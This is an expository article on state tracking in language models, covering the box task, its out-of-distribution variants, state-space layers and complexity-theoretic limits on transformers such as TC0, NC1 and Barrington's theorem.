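# State tracking beyond the training distribution: the limits of transformers and the effect of adding state-space layers

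## What is state tracking, and how do attention and state-space layers process a sequence?

State tracking means working out a system's current condition from its starting condition and the changes since then. People do it when they follow a card game, and computers do it when they run a program. Language models have to do it from text. Since at least 2020, researchers have argued that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is poorly suited to state tracking, especially when a test involves more changes than any training example did. Much recent work tries to fix this by adding layers that carry a running state.

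A story about three boxes illustrates the task. Box 1 holds an apple, Box 2 holds a key and a coin, and Box 3 is empty. Then four things happen.

| Change | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | apple | key, coin | empty |
| Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3 | apple | coin | key |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple, watch | coin | key |
| Remove the apple from Box 1 | watch | coin | key |
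| Move the watch from Box 1 to Box 3 | empty | coin | key, watch |

Box 3 ends up with the key and the watch, but no single sentence in the story gives its full contents. The last sentence to mention Box 3 accounts only for the watch, and the opening description, in which Box 3 is empty, is out of date. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the box task, which uses stories of this form with seven boxes and the same three operations.

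### The general problem

The state is everything about the system that can affect later answers. In this story, it is which objects are in which box. An update is a rule that maps each state to a next state. With four objects, each in one of three boxes or in none, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible states, however long the story is.

A machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to each input symbol is a finite automaton. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write its rule as

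qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where qₜ is the state after step t, σₜ is the symbol that arrives at step t, and δ is a fixed table giving the next state for every pair of state and symbol. Nothing earlier matters except through qₜ₋₁.

Updates can also combine into a single update before anyone applies them to a state. For example, swapping two cups twice is the same as doing nothing. The word problem asks which single update is equivalent to a whole sequence (a "word") of updates, when the updates come from a finite monoid, which is a finite set that contains every combination of its members and a do-nothing update. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the word problem as its formal version of state tracking and requires a solution to work on sequences of any length. Applying the combined update to the starting state gives the final state, so this is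 the automaton's question in another form. This form makes it easy to see that the grouping of updates doesn't matter, even though their order may. For updates a, b and c in that order, combining a with b first gives the same result as combining b with c first. Both of the architectures below use this fact.

Parity is the smallest interesting case of state tracking. The task is to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Merrill and colleagues describe it as a room with one light switch, where 1 flips the switch and 0 leaves it alone. In a shell game, the state is the arrangement of objects under the cups, and each update swaps two cups. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the same problem in three notations: a shell game, a sequence of permutations, and a Python session that shuffles the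 values of variables.

The cases differ in difficulty. Parity only requires counting the ones, because the order of the symbols does not matter. A shell game is harder because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves it under cup 3, but the same swaps in reverse order leave it under cup 2.

Following updates is also a different skill from understanding the sentences that describe them. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models on a line of people who trade places, asking whether one person stood to the left or right of another. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, was right 95% of the time before any swap and 54% after one swap, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o was still right 100% of the time after ten swaps, so a test of that length has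 not been hard for some time.

### Where it comes up in practice

Code is the clearest example of state tracking, since predicting what a program prints requires following the value of each variable from line to line. Merrill and colleagues also list chess (when moves are written only as the squares a piece leaves and reaches) and long narratives.

Conversation also requires state tracking. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes asking Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The paper connects the same weakness to lost coherence in long conversations and to failures of cooperation between agents. A software agent, meaning a model that edits files and runs commands over many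 steps, also has to track state, because after fifty edits the file on disk no longer matches the version it opened at the start.

In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models do well when each update overwrites a value, but on harder kinds of update their accuracy falls to chance once the input reaches between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. It is less clear how well such puzzles represent real work. Siems and colleagues note that architectures with much better scores on synthetic state tracking have shown only modest gains in ordinary language-model evaluations. They add that updates in real code are often hidden, as when a branch depends on a random number or on a reply from another system.

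### Attention

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In an attention layer each position computes three new vectors from its current one: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position t is then a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones,

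yₜ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ vⱼ, for j = 1, …, t, with wₜⱼ proportional to exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the weights add up to one. The better the key at position j matches the query at position t, the more of its value goes into the average. If nearly all the weight lands on one position, the layer has in effect looked up an earlier token; if the weight is even, the layer has averaged the whole text so far. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next layer starts from the result.

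The formula for yₜ does not use yₜ₋₁. Every input to the average comes from the layer below, so the hardware can compute all positions at once, which is a large part of why transformers train quickly. According to Vaswani and colleagues, an attention layer needs a constant number of consecutive operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number proportional to the length of the text. The model's design fixes the number of layers, so a text of ten thousand tokens passes through as many layers as a text of ten.

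Together, these two properties limit state tracking in a transformer that handles the box story one update at a time. The state after update t depends on the state after update t − 1, and a result computed at one position reaches later positions only in the next layer up. As Mozer and colleagues describe, each update therefore pushes the state at least one layer higher, until no layers remain. A model with forty layers could follow at most forty updates this way.

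A transformer doesn't have to process updates one at a time, because grouping them differently doesn't change the result. One layer can merge neighbouring updates into pairs, and the next can merge the pairs into fours. For parity on 1, 0, 1, 1, the pair (1, 0) is odd and the pair (1, 1) is even, so the whole sequence is odd. A thousand updates take about ten layers, because each layer doubles the group size and ten doublings exceed a thousand. Liu and colleagues construct a solution for parity that needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the ones and the feed-forward network converts the total to odd or even. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough to track arbitrary reorderings of five objects at every sequence length.

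Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, avoids the layer limit. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, along with the state recorded in it, but the model has to generate more tokens.

### Recurrent and state-space layers

A recurrent layer reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size state vector at every token: xₜ = g(xₜ₋₁, uₜ), where uₜ is the input at token t. This has the same form as the automaton's rule. Liu and colleagues observe that a recurrent network can imitate any automaton if g is flexible enough to represent the table δ, and the ten-thousandth update then needs no more layers than the first. But recurrence is slow because step t cannot begin until step t − 1 has finished, in both training and use, so training on a text of ten thousand tokens takes ten thousand consecutive steps.

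State-space layers keep the running state but make the update linear. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, write the recurrence as

xₜ = A(uₜ) xₜ₋₁ + B(uₜ) uₜ

The state xₜ is a list of N numbers. The N × N transition matrix A(uₜ) transforms the old state, and B(uₜ) adds the new input. Both can change from token to token, so different words can update the state differently. Neither depends on xₜ₋₁, so for a fixed input, the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a constant.

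Linearity is what makes parallel training possible. Write Aₜ for A(uₜ) and bₜ for B(uₜ)uₜ, and follow two steps:

x₂ = A₂(A₁x₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)x₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

Two consecutive linear steps merge into one, because their combined result is still a matrix times the old state plus a vector. The hardware can therefore merge the steps for tokens 1 and 2 at the same time as those for tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results. According to Terzić and colleagues, this procedure, called a parallel scan, takes a number of consecutive rounds proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. A non-linear g generally has no such shortcut, because g(g(x₀, u₁), u₂) does not simplify to a formula as short as g itself. Multiplying two full N × N matrices during a merge takes on the order of N³ operations, so designers restrict A to forms that require less computation, but each restriction limits the updates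 that the layer can express.

An automaton is easy to turn into a state-space layer if A is unrestricted. Each state of the automaton gets its own coordinate, so with three cups, a ball under cup 1 is represented as (1, 0, 0). The token "swap cups 1 and 2" gets the matrix that exchanges the first two coordinates, and B adds nothing, so the layer's state becomes (0, 1, 0). Terzić and colleagues describe this construction for any finite automaton, with one matrix per input symbol.

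Parity needs only a single number in place of a matrix. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof et al., 2024) gives a construction in which the state starts at 1, each 1 in the input multiplies it by −1, each 0 multiplies it by 1, and nothing is added. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state after each step is −1, −1, 1, −1.

| Input | (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
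| Multiplier | | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| State | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The final −1 correctly indicates that the number of ones, three, is odd. A layer could also count the ones and convert the total to odd or even at the end, but Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that the count grows until it exceeds the available precision, and that the conversion is hard to learn. The alternating sign only takes the values 1 and −1, but it requires a negative multiplier, which the standard forms of Mamba and several other popular state-space layers don't allow.

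A hybrid model combines attention layers and state-space layers. Attention keeps every earlier token available for exact lookup, so its memory use grows with the text, while a state-space layer compresses the earlier tokens into a state of constant size. IBM's Granite models interleave the two. According to IBM Research's *The quest to teach LLMs how to count*, this made the models much more efficient but did not give them a general ability to track state. Adding a recurrent layer is therefore not enough for state tracking, which depends largely on the layer's transition matrix.

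### Representing, learning and generalising

A test is in-distribution when its examples are new but come from the same source as the training examples, with the same statistics. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its examples differ systematically from the training examples. In this field they usually differ in length, and a model that stays accurate on sequences longer than any in its training shows length generalisation. For instance, *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) has a version of the box task with up to 6 updates in training and up to 26 in the test. Other properties can differ too. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with ones and zeros equally likely, and accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones but kept the length the same.

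*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's accuracy can fall on sequences longer than those it was trained on. In its task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap, and the model must name all five final colours. Training examples had 2 to 10 swaps. A seven-layer transformer got every new example in that range right. With 11 to 19 swaps it got 28.1% of examples completely right, and with 20 to 40 swaps it got none.

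Whether transformers can track state involves three separate questions: whether the architecture can represent the solution, whether training finds it, and whether what the model learns still works on longer inputs.

Expressivity is whether an architecture can represent a solution given ideal weights. This is a mathematical question, and the answer often depends on whether the solution must work at every length or only up to some limit. An architecture that provably cannot solve a task at every length may still solve it perfectly on sequences of a hundred updates.

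A transformer can fail to learn a solution that it is able to represent. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track reorderings of five objects over 100 steps, and varied how many of the correct intermediate states the training data revealed. Hiding states doesn't change what a network could compute with ideal weights, but as fewer states were revealed, the transformers often failed to find a good solution. An LSTM, an older non-linear recurrent network, stayed accurate throughout. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that transformers need very large training sets for simple state tracking even when the test is in-distribution, and that they need more data as sequences get longer.

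Even a recurrent layer that can express a solution and has learned it at the training length can still fail to generalise to longer sequences. In an experiment in *M²RNN* (2026), models learned to compose reorderings of three objects from sequences of length 128. Gated DeltaProduct, a state-space layer that can express the solution in theory, was close to perfect up to length 256 but failed on longer sequences. A GRU, an older non-linear network, stayed at 99.5% or better up to 512, the longest length tested.

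Jung and colleagues' transformer scored perfectly on 2 to 10 swaps, which shows that it could represent and learn the task at those lengths. Its score of zero on 20 to 40 swaps is harder to interpret. Seven layers may be too few for that many swaps, or there may be weights that would work but that training on short sequences did not favor.

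## What does the box task measure, and what makes a test in it out of distribution?

Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the box task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* after finding that an earlier test had overstated how well models track state. That test, from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), used stories about seven beakers of coloured liquid. A classifier read the contents of each beaker from a language model's internal vectors and was correct about 75% of the time. But Kim and Schuster found that the beaker still had its opening contents in 62.7% of the cases. In another 24.9% it had become empty, which a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" can reveal. The classifier was correct on 86.8% of the cases in these two easy groups and on 3.1% of the rest.

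### How the stories and questions work

A program writes the stories. It fills seven boxes with about two objects each, never more than three, choosing from 100 ordinary nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". It then picks 12 operations at random, each from those possible at that point, and turns everything into English with fixed templates. Every box gets a question before the first operation and after each one, so a story yields 7 × 13 = 91 questions, and the full test set of 990 stories has 90,090. Each question consists of the story so far plus an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 6 contains". An answer is right only if it names, in any order, every object in the box and no others.

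In one of Kim and Schuster's examples, five operations follow the opening description. The glass moves from Box 6 to Box 4, a gift goes into Box 5, the guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6, some milk goes into Box 4, and the mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3.

| Box | Opening contents | Final contents | Operations that touch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | painting | painting | 0 |
| 1 | bell | bell | 0 |
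| 2 | guitar | empty | 1 |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | egg | 1 |
| 4 | chemical | chemical, glass, milk | 2 |
| 5 | disk, wire | disk, gift, wire | 1 |
| 6 | glass, knife | guitar, knife | 2 |

The question is about Box 6, which contains the glass and the knife in the opening description. The first operation removes the glass and the third adds the guitar, so the answer is the guitar and the knife. The other three operations don't affect the answer.

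### Guessing, copying and memorising

A model could get some answers right just by repeating words that occur near "Box 6". Kim and Schuster therefore compare every model with a baseline that randomly names between zero and three objects from the clauses that mention the box in question. For Box 6, those objects are the glass, the knife and the guitar, so the baseline has eight possible answers, compared with 378 if it drew on all 13 objects in the story. A model must at least beat this baseline before we can say that it tracks anything.

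The task uses boxes and household objects because ordinary text gives a model no reason to expect, say, a guitar in Box 6. In a recipe, by contrast, eggs usually end up in a bowl, and a model trained on many recipes can predict that without following the one it is given. The task also has no "empty the box" operation, because such a sentence would let a model ignore everything before it.

Copying the opening description is a harder problem because it often gives the right answer, as it does for Boxes 0 and 1 in the example. Each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so a random set of questions contains many about boxes that no operation has touched. Kim and Schuster keep these questions but report accuracy separately for each number of operations that touch the queried box.

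Overall accuracy can hide large differences between touched and untouched boxes. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the original Llama model with 7 billion parameters and got an overall accuracy of 28.7%. The model was right 97.9% of the time on untouched boxes and 4.3% of the time on all the others, which is no better than the guesser. (These figures imply that about a quarter of the questions were about untouched boxes.) A touched box can still end up with its original contents if an object leaves and comes back, so Kim and Schuster also plot results separately for boxes with changed and unchanged contents.

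Memorising is mainly a risk when a model trains on the task, because it might learn the pattern of one story and fill in different nouns. To prevent this, Kim and Schuster give each opening state a signature, which lists the number of objects in each box in order, and they allow no signature to occur in both the training and the test stories. The example's signature is 1113122. They also distribute the dataset in a password-protected file to keep the questions out of the training data of future language models, and their code can generate new stories if the old ones leak.

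### The models of 2023, and the effect of code

Kim and Schuster first tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, with no training on the task and only two solved examples in the prompt. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guesser on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy was still above 25% after seven operations on the queried box. The Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the opening description, so they did well on unchanged boxes and got almost every changed one wrong. GPT-3 behaved similarly, but it often made mistakes after intervening operations even when repeating the description would have been correct. GPT-4 was considerably better than GPT-3.5, but its accuracy also declined as operations accumulated.

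OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but two public differences might explain why GPT-3.5 succeeded where GPT-3 failed. GPT-3.5 had trained on a large amount of code, and the version tested had also trained on human feedback. Kim and Schuster compared six models from the two families. The three that had trained on code, including one with no human feedback, all beat the three that had not. Kim and Schuster suggest that writing correct code requires following the values of variables, so code gives a stronger training signal for tracking than prose does.

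Six models from one company are limited evidence, and Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal then tested the idea on pairs of open models, in which the second model is the first with additional training on code. The code-trained model did clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. For the smallest Llama 2 and for Gemma, the gains were minor, and neither model in the pair beat the guesser on most of the harder questions. Model size and the amount of code may both matter. DeepSeek-Coder's additional training used 2 trillion tokens, compared with 500 billion for Code Llama.

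Extra training on mathematics helped much less. For example, it raised the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama from 45.5% to 47.9% on touched boxes. Tuning models to follow instructions or hold a conversation helped those without code training, especially small ones, but had mixed effects on code-trained models. A 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction tuning had the best result, 64.9% on touched boxes.

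These comparisons are good evidence that training on a lot of code helps, but they don't fully isolate the effect of code, because the code-trained model in each pair also trained for longer. The mathematics results aren't a good control for the extra training, because some of the mathematics datasets were tiny by comparison, as Kim and colleagues point out, and the large ones were used to train models that had already trained on code.

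A later paper, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), disputes the stronger claim that code or large size is necessary. It replaces the boxes with naturalistic narratives and finds that models, some with fewer than a billion parameters, do far better than the box results suggested. This is evidence about tracking in stories, so it doesn't show that such small models would pass the box task. The two results are compatible if the box task is harder than a story, or just more unusual.

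### Newer models

Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, shows how performance had changed since GPT-3.5. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tests it on a version of the task that rewords "Box 1 contains the apple" as "The apple is in Box 1". The original wording matches the question, so a model can answer about an untouched box by finding the same words earlier in the text and copying what came next. The new wording makes that harder. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama was right 91.3% of the time after one operation on the queried box, 72% after three and 57.3% after seven.

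The prompt made a large difference. With no examples or instructions, the same model scored only 28.8% after one operation. Much of the drop may come from the format, because the bare prompt ends in "contains the", which leaves no natural way to say that a box is empty. The paper traces a large share of CodeLlama-13B's errors under that prompt to empty boxes. Researchers should therefore check for formatting problems before treating low scores on the box task as failures to track state.

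There seem to be no published box-task scores for the leading general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. They would probably do well on the original 12 operations, since GPT-4o already handled ten position swaps without error in the test by Rezaee and colleagues. The recent box results come from open hybrid models trained on the task. *Flash PD-SSM* uses IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, mainly to compare state-space layers inserted into them.

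### What can differ between training and test

A test is out of distribution in length only if its stories are longer than those the model trained on. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses stories with up to 32 operations instead of 12, and a harder version also leaves half of the boxes empty so that each object moves more often. But the models train on stories of this kind too, so the test is difficult but not out of distribution in length.

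It is hard to say what is out of distribution for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with a two-example prompt, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in their training data. The term has a clear meaning once a model has been trained on a known set of box stories. Kim and Schuster trained T5-base, a small transformer pretrained mainly on text, in this way, using several versions of the dataset with deliberate mismatches between training and test.

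| Version | Training stories | Test stories | T5's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | up to 12 operations | same kind, new signatures | nearly perfect |
| NumOps | up to 2 operations | up to 12 operations | above 45% even on longer sequences |
| Vocab | rare objects, such as "furby" | common objects | slightly below Base |
| AltForms | different objects and wording | original objects and wording | much lower, but better than guessing |
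| AltForms + NumOps | different wording, up to 2 operations | original wording, up to 12 | no better than guessing |
| MoveContents | includes moves of a whole box | same kind | slightly below Base |
| AmbiRef | includes ambiguous object names | same kind | slightly below Base |

In AltForms, "Remove the car from Box 1" corresponds to "Take the furby out of Container A", and the two vocabularies share no words except "the" and "into". T5 coped to some extent with new wording alone and with more operations alone, but it did no better than guessing when the two were combined. Tests that change one thing at a time can therefore mislead, because a model that does well on longer stories in familiar wording may not do well on longer stories in general.

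Pretraining also mattered. A T5 model trained from random weights on the same box stories answered "empty" to almost every question.

MoveContents and AmbiRef are not distribution shifts in these experiments, because the training stories contain the same constructions as the test. They make the task harder to solve by searching for words. In the base version, the last sentence that names an object always determines where it is. MoveContents adds sentences like "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which don't name the object, so a model has to know what was in Box 2 at that moment. In AmbiRef, one box may hold a red guitar and another a blue one, so a model has to know which guitar is in Box 2 to understand "Move the guitar from Box 2". Nearly all of T5's mistakes on these two versions were on questions that depended on such sentences. Either version would become a distribution shift if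 its new construction appeared only in the test.

The original dataset does little to test unseen combinations of familiar parts. Every version keeps the signatures separate, so the arrangement of objects in a test story is always new in that limited sense. But no version holds back a particular combination, such as removing the guitar, so that "guitar" and "remove" appear separately in training and together only in the test.

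### From 6 operations to 26

*Flash PD-SSM* extends the NumOps idea to larger models and longer stories, with up to 6 operations in training and up to 26 in the test. Samples are spread evenly across lengths in both training and test. Otherwise, the most common lengths would dominate the average, and a model could appear to generalise well to longer stories because most of them had only seven or eight operations. A story with 26 operations and an opening description is about 250 words long, a trivial amount of text for a current model, so the difficulty lies in the number of updates.

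Length here means the total number of operations in the story, since the paper describes 26 as more than twice the original length. Kim and Schuster instead report results by the number of operations that affect a given box. A put or a removal touches one box and a move touches two, so if the three operations are equally common and act on random boxes, each touches an average of 4/3 boxes. With seven boxes, a given box has been touched about 1.1 times after 6 operations and about 5 times after 26. Kim and Schuster's graphs already went up to 7 operations per box.

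Under the same assumption, a model could answer around half of the questions by copying for stories with 1 to 6 operations, because those boxes are untouched, but only about 6% for stories with 7 to 26. A model that is always right about untouched boxes and right 80% of the time about touched ones, however long the story is, would score about 90% within the training range and 81% beyond it. Its score would drop only because fewer boxes are untouched in longer stories, but the drop could be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

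*Flash PD-SSM* reports one accuracy for the training range and one for the longer stories, so some of the drop between them probably comes from this change in the mix of questions. Comparing two models on the same longer stories avoids this problem. But the accuracy on those stories is an average over 20 lengths, so it doesn't show whether a model's accuracy declines slowly or stays perfect up to some length and then drops sharply.

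### What the task leaves out

The box task is deliberately artificial. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* argues that following objects through numbered boxes is unlike the implicit updating that people do when they read. Kim and Schuster anticipate a related objection, that few people could hold seven boxes in memory. They reply that a transformer can look back at the whole text, so it should be compared with a person who can reread it. They report that they had no trouble themselves under those conditions, but they didn't test anyone else.

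For state tracking, the more important omissions are in the operations. The program only generates possible operations, so no story contains an instruction such as "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3. A reader who tracks each box would see that such an instruction changes nothing. The base version also never has two objects with the same name. AmbiRef does have two guitars, but they differ in colour or size, and the model has to include the adjective in its answer. An object that has left the story never returns, because every put operation introduces a new one.

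Together these restrictions permit a shortcut. When a model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it can treat the jar as gone from every box, without checking which box the sentence mentions, and still answer correctly. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds evidence that CodeLlama-13B does something close to this, and that it often fails when a story contains a second jar, an impossible removal or an object that comes back.

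## What has been proved about the limits of attention-only models?

Such shortcuts are harder to use in a shell game, because no sentence mentions the ball after the start. Suppose there are five cups and the ball is under cup 1. Swapping cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5 leaves the ball under cup 5. The same four swaps in the opposite order leave it under cup 2.

An attention layer that weights the four swaps equally produces the same output for these two games. It represents each swap as a vector and averages the vectors, and an average doesn't depend on order. Transformers usually add a position vector to each token's vector, but this doesn't fix the problem by itself, because the average is then the mean of the swap vectors plus the mean of the position vectors, and both means are the same in the two games.

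The average preserves the order of the swaps if a feed-forward network first combines each swap with its position, so that "swap 1 and 2 at step 1" and "swap 1 and 2 at step 4" get unrelated vectors. The average then contains a complete record of the game, but later layers still have to compute the ball's position from that record. A lookup table would be far too large, because five cups allow ten different swaps, so there are 10²⁰ possible games of twenty swaps.

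Attention can also put all its weight on one position. To trace the ball that ends under cup 5, a model can look up the last swap involving cup 5. If that swap was with cup 4, the model then looks up the last earlier swap involving cup 4, and so on. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so each needs another layer.

None of this proves a limit, since a deep transformer might combine averages and lookups in some cleverer way. The main theoretical argument covers every possible way at once. It has three premises:

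1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only compute functions in a class called TC0.
2. The word problem for S5, the set of all reorderings of five objects, is at least as hard as every problem in a class called NC1.
3. NC1 contains problems that are not in TC0.

If all three are true, no such transformer can solve the S5 word problem at every length. Mathematicians have proved the first two, but the third is a conjecture.

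### Transformers as shallow circuits

A circuit computes an answer from a string of bits by passing the bits through gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the computation takes if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so complexity theorists study families with one circuit for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

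TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, for some fixed k. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but only polynomially, for example as n³. In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to log n. NC1 contains TC0 because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can do a threshold gate's counting.

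Parity is in TC0. For each odd k, two threshold gates can check whether exactly k inputs are 1, with one testing for at least k and the other for fewer than k + 1. An OR gate then combines the results for all odd k. The circuit's depth does not grow with the number of inputs, so the argument about S5 does not apply to parity.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the first premise for transformers with logarithmic precision, where each number has on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. That is enough bits to identify any position in the input (16 bits can distinguish 65,536 positions), but too few to store a whole long text in one vector. At this precision, a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute each of a transformer's basic operations, such as adding n numbers for an attention average. The number of layers is fixed, so stacking the circuits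 for all the layers still gives constant depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that one simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Earlier results had placed transformers in a version of TC0 that allows unrelated circuits for different lengths. That version contains some problems that no algorithm can solve, which makes it hard to compare with ordinary computation. They suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

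*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that transformers remain in TC0 even if each number has polynomially many bits, say n² for an input of length n. This largely rules out low precision as the source of the limit. For an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, the proof needs no rounding, but this version leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most real transformers. Real models use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, so they are weaker than the models in either proof once inputs are long enough.

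According to Chiang, transformers can check whether the brackets match in a logical formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). But deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if the conjecture holds, no fixed transformer can do this for formulas of every length.

### Why five objects are enough

The second premise, which David Barrington proved in the 1980s, is that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1. This means that the problem is in NC1 and that very shallow circuits can translate any other NC1 problem into it. A constant-depth solution for the S5 word problem would therefore give one for every problem in NC1.

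Barrington proves that tracking shuffled cups is as hard as evaluating formulas by representing each formula as a list of moves. If the formula is true, the moves send all five cups around a cycle, and if it is false, they leave every cup in place. Suppose list a represents one formula and list b another. To represent "both are true", the combined list is a, then b, then a undone, then b undone. If the first formula is false, a does nothing and b is played and then undone, so the cups end where they started. The same happens if the second is false. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, and the cups don't return to where they started.

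With five cups, some choices of a and b make the result another cycle of all five, which can then go into the next AND. NOT takes only one extra fixed cycle, and any formula can be written with AND and NOT. Each level of AND makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of at most about n² moves.

The method fails with fewer than five cups. With three, playing and undoing two lists always leaves either a rotation of the cups or no change. Rotations of three cups give the same result in either order, so the second level of AND always leaves the cups unchanged. With four cups, this happens at the third level. A group, which is a set of updates that can all be undone, is soluble if this process always ends. Terzić and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem that places the word problem of every soluble group in TC0. Five is the smallest number of cups for which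 the process never ends. It also never ends for A5, which contains only the reorderings of five cups made from an even number of swaps.

The hard case doesn't need a large vocabulary either. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes a machine with five states and two commands. One command moves every state to the next in a circle, and the other rotates the first four states and leaves the fifth alone. Sequences of these commands can produce all 120 reorderings of the five states, so tracking this machine is complete for NC1.

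Merrill and colleagues found the same structure in chess. They set up a board with five black pieces in a row and showed that a fixed sequence of 12 moves exchanges two of them, with a white piece moving back and forth to fill White's turns. Any sequence of reorderings can therefore be translated into chess moves, so a model that could always report the final board could also solve the S5 word problem. Because such games consist of hundreds of pointless-looking moves, this is evidence about chess in the worst case rather than about games that people play.

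### The unproved premise

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, on the reasonable evidence that decades of work have produced no constant-depth circuits for problems like S5.

This may change soon, since AI systems have recently settled several famous questions in complexity theory and algorithms. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, and an OpenAI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from the same month, still assumes TC0 ≠ NC1.

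If the two classes turned out to be equal, the argument against transformers would fail. Transformers might still be unable to track five cups at every length, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute. Training one to do it would be a separate problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to test the conjecture. If a transformer learned a problem like S5 and then generalised perfectly to harder instances than it had trained on, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the problem is outside TC0, because transformers also fail to learn some problems in TC0, including parity.

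### Parity and the influence of one symbol

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved limits that don't depend on any conjecture, but they concern a simplified transformer or a weaker kind of failure. His strongest result is that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity at every length. In hard attention, each attention head (one of several lookups that a layer performs in parallel) reads only the position with the highest score.

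The proof relies on the fact that some input symbols produce very high attention scores. An adversary can place a few of these symbols so that the first layer's heads attend to them and almost nothing else, then do the same for each later layer. For any such transformer, fixing a small share of the symbols, say 1%, is enough to make the output depend on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c doesn't grow with the length of the input. Parity depends on every symbol, so for long inputs the adversary can always find a bit to flip that changes the parity but not the model's answer.

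By contrast, a hard-attention transformer can easily check that a string contains only ones. One head attends to a zero if there is one, and the model then rejects the string. In this task, a single symbol can determine the answer regardless of the others, which never happens with parity.

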